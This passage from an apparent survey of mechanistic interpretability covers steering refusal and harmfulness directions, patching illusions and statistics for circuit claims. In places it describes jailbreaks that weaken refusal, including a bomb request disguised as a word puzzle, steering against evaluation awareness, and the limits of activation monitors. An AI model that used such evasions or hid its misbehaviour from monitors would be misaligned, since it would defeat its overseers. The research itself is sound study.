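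When Zhao and colleagues steered harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". This is strong evidence, because a vector that only promoted refusal would have pushed the model towards "No". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which they take to mean that the model still judged the request harmless. This result is weaker evidence, because the answer would also have been "No" if the refusal direction carried some information about harm but pushed even harder towards refusing words. In a forum reply about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers added that when the model is steered without the forced choice between two words, it sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still answers with something like "No".

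The harmfulness direction comes closer than the refusal direction to reproducing the rule's condition, because it changes the model's answer about whether a request is harmful as well as whether the model helps. It also explains some failures to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that with certain jailbreaks the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal remained strong, so the model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

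Later studies build on the distinction between detecting harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) extracts the two signals at the same two positions and proposes a defence against jailbreaks that couples them. Joad and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhang and Sun that draws a similar distinction. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, the activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses overlap with those for requests it answers. An averaged harmful-minus-harmless vector may therefore represent the refusals the rule requires better than mistaken ones.

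### A harmful request that Claude missed

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's assistants, produces refusals. Anthropic's researchers described the model's computation in terms of features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and mapped which features activate or suppress others on a given prompt. The researchers found that features for particular dangers, such as hacking backdoors, feed into general "harmful request" features, which in turn activate features that produce a refusal.

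In one experiment, a prompt disguised the word "bomb" as a word puzzle and asked for instructions for making one. Haiku solved the puzzle and began to answer, then refused a sentence later. Its internal features suggested that it had not connected the word with the request for instructions. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb as soon as the model had written the word, the "harmful request" features became active and the model could refuse immediately.

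Activating features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts, at a range of strengths, raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to at most 6%. These features are a more informative comparison than a random vector because they concern the same subject. The small increase suggests that the refusal depended on recognising what the user wanted, and that talk of bombs was not enough.

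The researchers reproduced part of the rule's condition by supplying the missing fact about the request, and the model's own later features then produced a refusal. But they tested only one prompt, and they needed ten times the activation that the feature reached later in the same answer. The prompt was also harmful already, so the result does not show what the feature would do in a harmless request.

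### Declining as the default

Haiku appears to follow the second rule. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of such a person. Anthropic's researchers found that the model declines by default. Its "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation with a user, and unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features further. When a name is familiar, "known answer" features suppress these features and the model answers.

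For a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, as this account predicts. The researchers then activated the "known answer" features for the question about Michael Batkin. The "can't answer" features weakened, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

They repeated the test by asking Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers. Haiku normally replies that it cannot name one with confidence. When they activated the "known answer" features, it made one up, and stronger activation had a stronger effect. They report activating the features only for these two unfamiliar names.

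Activating the same features led the model to name a sport in one case and a paper in the other, so the features did not encode a particular answer. They seem to have signalled that an answer was available, and the rest of the network then produced something of the right type. This fits the second sense of reproduction, in which the model applies a rule to new material. It is also some evidence for the third, because the intervention activated what appears to be the network's own signal for the condition.

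Attempts to make Haiku decline a question it would normally answer had mixed results. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the question about Michael Jordan sometimes produced words suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features in that question did not make Haiku decline, which the researchers had not expected. If their account is right, the name Jordan may still have activated the "known answer" features, which would have kept suppressing the default of declining. The model would then decline only if the "unknown name" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. The features they found may also be only part of the mechanism. The researchers lean towards this explanation because most interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activations.

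*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) had more success with known names. Steering with sparse autoencoder features for familiar and unfamiliar entities made a chat model refuse questions about familiar entities and make up facts about unfamiliar ones. These features also disrupt attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the final token. A model steered towards "unfamiliar" may therefore decline because the fact no longer reaches that token. The intervention would then have triggered the rule indirectly, by blocking information the rule depends on.

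### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Haiku seems to use a looser condition than "decline if the answer is unknown". When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Recognising the name was apparently enough for Haiku to respond as if it had the answer. The models with a planted Latin phrase had also learned a looser condition than their developers intended.

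The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a related case in Arabic. The model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering its entity features still works. This also suggests that the features respond to familiarity rather than to whether the model's answer is correct. Another forum post, *Abstention geometry*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B has separate representations of whether a question can be answered and whether the model will decline to answer it. If so, declining resembles refusal, where a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still help with it.

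These rules also seem to build on features that models learned before chat training. Ferrando et al. used an autoencoder trained on a base model, but its features affected the chat model's refusals. In Haiku, features for particular kinds of harm mostly responded to ordinary training text, while the general "harmful request" features typically responded to conversations with a user. Anthropic's researchers suggest that pretraining teaches the model about many separate dangers and that later training connects them to refusal. Refusal training in the small copying networks similarly seemed to reuse existing components.

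### How far laboratories rely on these tools

Haiku is several generations behind Anthropic's current models. Anthropic steered a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses this experiment as its motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The experiment weakens a signal instead of activating one, so it does not test whether activation is sufficient to produce a behaviour.

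Researchers are still working out which components to activate. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether activating it will steer behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary results, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading their output. Anthropic now uses tools that translate internal activity into text as the basis for monitors on its production systems, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough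 to be a primary line of defence.

A monitor has to predict behaviour from activations, but a direction that steers well may predict poorly, as in the model trained to print "§". Zhao and colleagues tested prediction directly by using the harmfulness signal to classify requests. It correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that relied on persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

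## Why an intervention can succeed without revealing the mechanism

Adding almost any of 11 directions made chat models refuse harmless requests, so researchers could not tell from the refusals alone which direction the models rely on when a request is harmful. Every sufficiency test has this limitation, because producing a behaviour does not explain it. Researchers have studied the problem using proofs, toy networks small enough to calculate by hand, and patches into networks that cannot have learned the rule being tested.

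### Sufficient, but not necessary or unique

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the gap using three kinds of question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence that answers one kind does not answer the next. The first, associational, is whether an activation goes together with a behaviour. The second, interventional, is whether changing the activation changes the behaviour. The third, counterfactual, is what would have happened on one particular input if the activation had been different.

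Their first case study is a typical patching result. A researcher sets a group of components, S, to chosen values, the behaviour appears, and the paper calls S "the mechanism". The experiment has established only this:

*average output with S set to the chosen values ≠ average output with S left alone*

The claim that the behaviour needs S is a different statement, about a single input *x₀*:

*output on x₀ with S removed ≠ output on x₀ with S in place*

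The first line doesn't cover other groups of components or what happens when S is removed. Patching S could therefore make "Alice works as a" end in "builder" even if components entirely outside S produce "builder" in ordinary Bob sentences.

Taken literally, the first line is weaker than the usual meaning of "sufficient", because an intervention that made the model write nonsense would also satisfy it. A sufficiency test must also show that the output moved towards the rule's answer, and recovery measures that movement.

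A component must also be unique to count as the mechanism, and passing both tests does not show that it is. Suppose one component sends the name to a second, which sends it to a third. Restoring any of the three can bring back "builder" and removing any of them can prevent it, so all three pass both tests even though none is the whole mechanism.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) gives an example of different steering vectors producing similar behaviour. The researchers trained vectors that make a model treat a codename as something else, such as "City 12345" as London or "abcdef" as division by four. They compared these with a simpler vector, the average activation on the real concept minus that on the codename. In early layers the simpler vector also worked well, despite its very low cosine similarity with the trained one. Retraining from different random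 seeds produced vectors that had little in common. All these vectors may still share a small effective part and differ mainly in directions that later layers ignore, so the results are evidence of many usable vectors but not necessarily of many mechanisms.

The practical response is to test in both directions. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to run both noising and denoising, although they regard necessity as a counterfactual claim that interventions alone cannot settle. That view seems too pessimistic for neural networks, because a researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without S, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. The researcher still has to specify what value replaces S and whether later components may react to the change. A researcher can test whether S is unique only against a definite list of alternatives,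 such as all the attention heads in a model.

Joshi and colleagues also examined the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. They had to use their own judgement about how much verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" imply. They attribute the result to unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

### A pathway the network does not normally use

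A patch can also produce the right output by a route that is inactive in ordinary runs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, illustrate this with an activation made up of three numbers. Input A calls for the behaviour and input B is neutral:

*activation on A = (2, 0, 1)*

*activation on B = (0, 0, 0)*

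*output = second number + third number*

The output is 1 on A and 0 on B. The first number differs most between the two inputs, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second number can change the output but is 0 on both inputs. Only the third number both differs between the inputs and affects the output.

Suppose a researcher patches along the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two numbers and leaves out the third.

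1. The difference between the activations is (2, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0) = (2, 0, 1).
2. Its extent along *v* is the dot product, (2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0)/√2 = √2.
3. The patch adds √2 × *v* = (1, 1, 0) to the activation on B.
4. The new activation is (1, 1, 0), so the output is 1 + 0 = 1.

Recovery is complete, although the number that normally produces the output has not changed. Patching the three numbers separately reveals the problem:

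| Patched from A into B | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third number | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction *v* | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The patch reads a difference from the first number and writes part of it into the second, where it affects the output.

The survey bases this example on *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The paper calls a direction causally disconnected, like the first number here, if no value along it can change the output. A dormant direction, like the second number, has almost no effect when a researcher swaps its values between ordinary inputs, but a large effect at unusual values. A patch along the sum of the two directions can create a pathway that the network did not use before.

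They demonstrated this in GPT-2 Small with the John-and-Mary sentences. To work out which name to copy, the model uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They looked for that signal with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to learn a direction along which patching gives the desired answer. They learned one direction in an MLP and one in the residual stream after the same layer, then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. In the table, 0% means the model's preference for the original name did not change, and anything above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

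| What they patched | Loss of preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

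If this MLP normally supplied the name-order signal, patching its whole activation should have worked. Instead, the patch made the model slightly more confident of the original name. Removing the part of the learned direction that cannot influence the output also reduced the direction's effect by more than two thirds. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction there carries a signal that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so it could not have learned anything about names, and still found a direction in it with an even stronger effect.

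They found the same pattern for facts in the larger model GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along learned directions in the MLPs made the model give the other landmark's location, but the effect vanished without the disconnected part, and patching a whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also proved that every patch of this kind corresponds to a small edit of the MLP's weights. This may explain why researchers had been able to edit a fact successfully in layers that do not seem to store it.

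Makelov and colleagues expect such pathways to be common. An MLP's internal vector is typically four times as wide as the residual stream. If a signal passes from an early component to a late one, an unused MLP between them probably has one direction that reflects the signal and another that could write it to the residual stream. Their argument is informal, and they did not measure how often ordinary patches go wrong in this way.

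### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call these results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that a good direction can fail the test of removing its disconnected part. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises.

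Their toy network copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second plus the third. Only the third number carries *x* to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is the correct direction to patch. This direction is the sum of two parts. The first, (0, −0.4, 0.8), cannot affect the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. The second is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from a run with *x* = 5 into one with *x* = 1 gives an output of 5 along the full direction but only 1.8 along the second part. Makelov and colleagues' standard would therefore classify the correct direction as an illusion.

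This result depends on the length of the remainder, which is less than 1. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescaled the remainder to that length. In their example, rescaling removes the apparent illusion, although they expect it to make the illusion larger. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. However, the wrong direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5, because with only one output the remainder points the same way whichever direction the researcher starts from. Wu and colleagues' broader point therefore holds for this network, where the test cannot distinguish the right direction from the wrong one. The test is more informative in a real MLP, which writes to hundreds of dimensions.

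Their criticisms of the experiments are harder to answer. GPT-2 Small gives the right name in 91.6% of these sentences, and the MLP patch switched 4.2% of the answers. Wu and colleagues regard that as a failure to find anything, not as a misleading success. The preference can also fall by a large fraction without changing the answer. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the preference has halved. In the experiment on facts the answers did change, but each direction had to work only for the pair it was trained on, so it could have learned simply to return one particular answer.

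Neither experiment shows a patch that changes most answers on new inputs through a dormant pathway. Both groups warn against learning a direction from too few examples and agree about the evidence from the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues found a direction that switched about 70% of answers. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream because everything passed to later layers goes through it, so information has fewer ways to bypass a patch there. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a pathway that only an intervention activates counts as a fact about the network or an artefact of the method. It is an artefact for a researcher who wants to know how the unmodified network follows a rule.

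### Activations the network never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that an ordinary steering vector can activate an unused part of a network, just as a direction learned by gradient descent can.

In their example, inputs of class A produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units read the four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Each outputs zero if its sum is negative, and the network answers "A" if any unit is above zero:

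*unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5*

*unit 2 = b − 0.5*

*unit 3 = a + b − c − d*

On class A inputs, either unit 1 or unit 2 is active. Unit 3 is silent on all four natural activations. The steering vector is the class A average minus the class B average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two class B activations gives:

| Activation after steering | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
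| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The vector succeeds on both inputs, but the answers alone don't reveal that it works differently on each. On the first input, it works only through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. On the second, it works through unit 1, which ordinary class A inputs also use.

Patching can move activations outside their natural distribution even when all the patched values come from real runs. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius *r*. A patch that takes the first coordinate from a point at the far right and the second from a point at the top lands √2 × *r* from the centre, about 41% beyond the edge. Grant and colleagues prove that if a researcher patches enough pairs of coordinates, some patches will land outside the natural region for every shape except a box lined up with the axes.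 They also measured three methods in use, including patches with averaged differences and sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

An unusual activation is harmless if it is unusual only in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues therefore judge the harm by the claim the experiment is meant to support. They suggest checking which units an intervention switches on, and moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural activations.

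Their example shows a weakness in that last check. After the correction, both steered activations become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network no longer answers "A" for either. They take this as confirmation that the unusual state caused the effect, but (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is exactly the average of the two natural class A activations, and none of the three units activates on it. A mixture of natural activations can be unnatural, so the correction also rules out the success that came through an ordinary unit.

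Another remedy is to discourage unusual activations while learning where to patch. Grant and colleagues do this by penalizing the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations with the same properties. In an artificial task, this reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. They caution that a smaller divergence reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating hidden pathways. An intervention that looks harmless in one context can also change the answer in another, and nobody can test every context.

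The strength of an intervention is easier to monitor. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. A vector of length 5 added to a stream of length 50 has a relative strength of 0.1, which can be compared across layers and models. Raj also chose strengths that reduced a model's accuracy on three general benchmarks by no more than a set amount. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings met both the behavioural and the accuracy requirements on new data, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. Settings that passed could still harm abilities that the benchmarks do not cover.

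Sparse autoencoders need a separate precaution, because their reconstruction of an activation is never perfect. If a researcher edits a feature and then replaces the original activation with the edited reconstruction, the model also loses everything the autoencoder failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how to avoid this by adding only the change:

*new activation = original activation + (edited reconstruction − unedited reconstruction)*

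With this formula, an edit that changes no feature leaves the model exactly as it was.

### What a random vector rules out

Adding even a small vector to a model's activations may change its behaviour just by disturbing the computation, as random directions did in two of the studies of instructions. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length in the same place.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used this control for a vector that makes Gemma 2 9B explain things through analogies. The vector raised an overall score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it at about 3.22. This rules out that adding any vector of that size would have had the same effect. The control's results can vary between models. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Rotating them within random planes had little or no effect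 in five of the six models tested.

A random vector is an easy control to beat. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude. Adding a random vector of length 10 therefore moves the activations only about 0.16 along the direction that affects the behaviour. Many vectors computed from real text would move them further, even if they were unrelated to the rule.

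Raj also used two stricter controls. In the first, he computed vectors from the same pairs of examples after shuffling which member of each pair showed the behaviour. These vectors keep whatever is typical of the text but lose the contrast between examples with and without the behaviour. In the second, he matched control vectors to the real ones by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated material, so that both disturbed the model equally. Across four models and seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, the real vectors had substantially larger effects than all three kinds of control.

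Outperforming a random control still does not show what a steering vector represents. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random ones under different encodings of the answer options. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original encoding and about zero with a reversed one. The steering vectors clearly did not act like random noise, but part of their effect seems to have depended on how the answers were written rather than on what they meant.

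Another control uses the same vector with a different question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether Claude models can detect a concept that researchers have added to their activations. A vector that merely made "yes" more likely would also make a model report detecting a concept. The researchers therefore added the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. At high enough strengths the answers became incoherent. A random vector would be a poor substitute for this control because there is no reason to expect it to favour "yes".

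None of these controls detects a dormant pathway. A direction that works by activating such a pathway can easily outperform random vectors, because most random vectors barely activate it.

### When removing a component changes nothing

The failures so far make a component look more important than it is. Ablating a component can make it look less important than it is when backup components take over, as happens with GPT-2's name-copying heads. The behaviour then survives even though the network normally uses the ablated component.

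Suppose an attention head raises the right name's lead over the wrong one by 3 logits (the numbers here are invented). When a researcher removes the head, a later backup head that had contributed nothing adds 2.1 logits, so the lead falls by only 0.9. If the researcher removes the head again but holds every later head's output at its value from the intact run, the lead falls by the full 3.

| Later heads after the removal | Change in the lead |
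|---|---|
| free to react | −0.9 |
| held at their original values | −3.0 |

Both experiments measure what would have happened without the head, but they hold different things fixed, and Joshi and colleagues say a claim of necessity must specify what is held fixed. The result shows how well the network performs without the head if the later heads can adjust, and how much the head contributed to the normal run if they can't. The difference between the two results, 2.1, is the amount the later heads compensate.

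Holding later components fixed does not help in an OR arrangement, where both routes were already active before the intervention. The researcher has to remove the two heads together. The number of tests grows quickly, since ten candidate heads form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Removing more heads also does more general damage, so the researcher needs to compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size.

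A sparse autoencoder may split one concept across several features. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that removing only one of them can then make the model seem to rely on the concept less than it does. This may be another reason why removing GPT-2's "encryption" feature did not fix its failures on sentences about keys.

The ablation itself may also cause the compensation. Setting a head's output to zero can put the network in a state that no input would produce, and a backup may become active only in that state. The backup would then look like part of the mechanism even though it does nothing in ordinary runs. Replacing the head's output with its value from another ordinary input makes this less likely. A failed necessity test shows only that the network can produce the behaviour without the component, unless the researcher has also measured the component's direct contribution and removed the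 likely backups along with it.

### An explanation that fits any network

Some researchers go beyond single components and test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For the John-and-Mary sentences, an algorithm might first record whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then use that order to choose the answer. To test for this algorithm, researchers need a mapping that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They use the mapping to swap the value of one variable between two runs, then check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches that prediction.

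Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test means nothing if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The proof has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer
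- every output is reachable from some activation in every layer
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps
- the network performs the task correctly

The second assumption makes the match possible. If every input produces a distinct activation, a complex enough mapping can identify the input, look up the algorithm's answer and select an activation that leads to that answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

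Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. They learned flexible mappings for the John-and-Mary task on untrained Pythia language models, whose weights were random. The mappings reached 100% accuracy, although an untrained model cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex mapping was almost perfect at every stage of training, but the model itself only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Flexible mappings also hid differences between layers. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear mappings worked less well in the last layer than in earlier ones, while flexible mappings worked almost equally well in every layer.

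One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but cannot look up answers. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively reassuring but cannot justify it formally, because networks may store some information in ways that no linear mapping can recover. Linear mappings were also sometimes more accurate than the network itself, which suggests that some of the accuracy can come from the mapping. Makelov and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since a single learned direction was enough to produce an effect in an MLP with random weights.

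The other reply is to test the mapping on new inputs that differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. The flexible mappings worked on unseen sentences containing familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested them on sets with no names in common. A mapping that had captured how the network tracks the order of names should not depend on which names they are. It is also useful to learn the same mapping on an untrained copy of the network, because any success there must come from the mapping.

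The theorem also has limits in practice. For one algorithm in the small network, even the flexible mappings stayed at about 50%, which is chance, apparently because they were not complex enough. The theorem does not apply directly to most interventions in this literature. Copying an attention head's output or adding an averaged difference involves no learned mapping that could do the extra computation. The risk that the intervention itself does this computation grows as researchers train more of it to produce the answer they are looking for.

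### Objections and controls

| Objection | Control | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| The component is sufficient but neither necessary nor unique | Remove it as well as restoring it, and test a stated list of alternatives | Whether alternatives outside the list also work |
| The patch uses a dormant pathway | Patch the parts of the direction separately, patch the whole component, and test on many new inputs | How common such pathways are in large models |
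| The network never produces the inserted activation | Use values from ordinary runs, keep the strength moderate, and check which units switch on | Which unusual activations are harmless, since natural values can form unnatural combinations |
| Any disturbance would have the same effect | Compare with vectors matched for length, with shuffled labels, and with equal side effects | What the successful vector represents, and by which route it acts |
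| Other components compensate for an ablation | Hold later components fixed, and remove suspected backups together | Whether there are backups that nobody has suspected |
| A complex mapping can fit any explanation | Restrict the mapping, test on new kinds of input, and repeat on an untrained network | How complex a mapping should be when the network may not store information linearly |

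## How much testing a claim needs

Patching one activation into one prompt gives an exact result, because repeating the run produces the same output. Generalising from that result introduces uncertainty. For example, "This head restores 60% of the behaviour" is a claim about all prompts of a certain kind, based on a sample of them. Selection adds to the uncertainty, because the researcher has usually tried many components and reported the ones that worked best.

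### Why the best heads look better than they are

In an invented example, a researcher patches each of a model's 400 attention heads on the same 100 prompts and measures how much each patch raises the probability of the rule's answer. Each head's rise has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across prompts, so its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10/√100, or 1 point.

If no head has any real effect, the 400 averages will still scatter around zero, and the ten highest will average about +2.3 points. On 100 new prompts, the same ten heads will average about zero.

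Now suppose that the heads' true effects differ too, with a standard deviation of 1 point around zero.

*measured effect = true effect + sampling error*

A head can reach the top ten because its true effect is large or because these 100 prompts happened to favour it. True effects and errors vary equally here, so about half of what the researcher measures in the top ten is error. In general, for bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, the share of the measured effect that survives on new prompts is

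*share that survives = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)*

| Prompts used to rank the heads | Ten best heads, same prompts | Same heads, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +3.3 points | +1.6 points |
| 400 | +2.6 points | +2.1 points |
| 1,600 | +2.4 points | +2.2 points |

More prompts make the estimate more honest and also pick better heads, which is why the last column rises.

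Effects that are large compared with their errors hardly shrink when retested on new data. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) measured, in three Qwen3 models, what share of an activation shift caused by reinforcement learning a single attention head could produce. The strongest head in each model produced 44%, 37% and 54% of the shift on the responses used to rank the heads, and 44%, 37% and 56% on 60 other responses.

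Selection error also arises when a researcher tries every layer, several steering strengths or five candidate vectors and reports the best result.

### Held-out prompts and multiple comparisons

The remedy is to set some prompts aside at the start, choose the components using only the other prompts, and report the effect on those set aside. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) did this for heads that make a model follow a hint about which answer letter to pick. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) fixed its list of heads before any training runs and compared those heads with three random sets from the same layers.

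Held-out prompts are no longer held out once a researcher uses the results to adjust the heads. They also test the heads only on the kinds of variation they include. If every prompt uses the same sentence pattern, a head that works only for that pattern will pass.

Testing many heads for any effect at all also produces false alarms. With the usual 5% threshold, about 20 of 400 heads with no effect will look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/400 = 0.000125, and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. In the invented example, this raises the cutoff from about 2 points to 3.8, which only one or two heads would exceed. Researchers who can tolerate some false alarms often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the heads they report.

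A correction doesn't make the measured size of an effect accurate. If a head passes a threshold of 3.8 points, chance probably inflated its measured effect, so the effect still needs to be measured on new prompts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar result in a language model with random weights, where some activations correlate with whether a film review is positive. A correction would remove those correlations. Other false findings are far above chance but no larger than in a random network, so the paper recommends running the whole analysis on such a network for comparison.

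The right comparison depends on the claim. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires a patch to beat two controls: patching an equal number of random heads, and patching the same heads from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens. The second control helps show that an effect depends on particular tokens. But if the claim is that the heads carry an abstract rule, success with different tokens would be evidence for it.

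### How many prompts, and which settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small varies between prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean. With that much variation, estimating the mean to within 10% with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.1)², or about 100 prompts. Fast estimates from gradients were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean, so they would need 400 or more prompts.

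Fast estimates can still be enough to shortlist strong heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-70B, they identified 19 of the top 20 heads found by full patching, although the two rankings agreed only moderately across all heads.

Choosing a whole circuit is less reliable, because many connections lie close to the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues tested this with bootstrap resampling. They drew new datasets of the same size from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and reran the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

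Testing more prompts can't settle disagreements that come from how the analysis is done. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 Small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The circuit lay mainly in early layers in 47.9% of cases and mainly in late layers in 43.6%. Mahale turned each circuit into a short standard description, and 73.2% of pairs had different descriptions. Holding the sample of prompts fixed lowered that figure to 73.1%, while holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered it to 59.4%.

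Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed, but in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on two rules: copy from the prompt when given one cue, and answer from memory when given another. Ablations had shown that the two rules used different components in six of these networks, and the method detected the difference.

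Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 study were not interchangeable, because the prompts one circuit got right barely predicted which ones another would. Part of this evidence is weak. A third of the circuits had only ten of the network's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, which is no better than chance for a choice between two names. Circuits performing at chance will disagree whatever the network does. But larger and more accurate circuits also failed on different prompts, which chance doesn't explain. For a claim about particular components, it therefore makes sense to repeat the search under several reasonable settings and keep the components that recur, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend for repeated runs.

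### Bounds that survive early stopping

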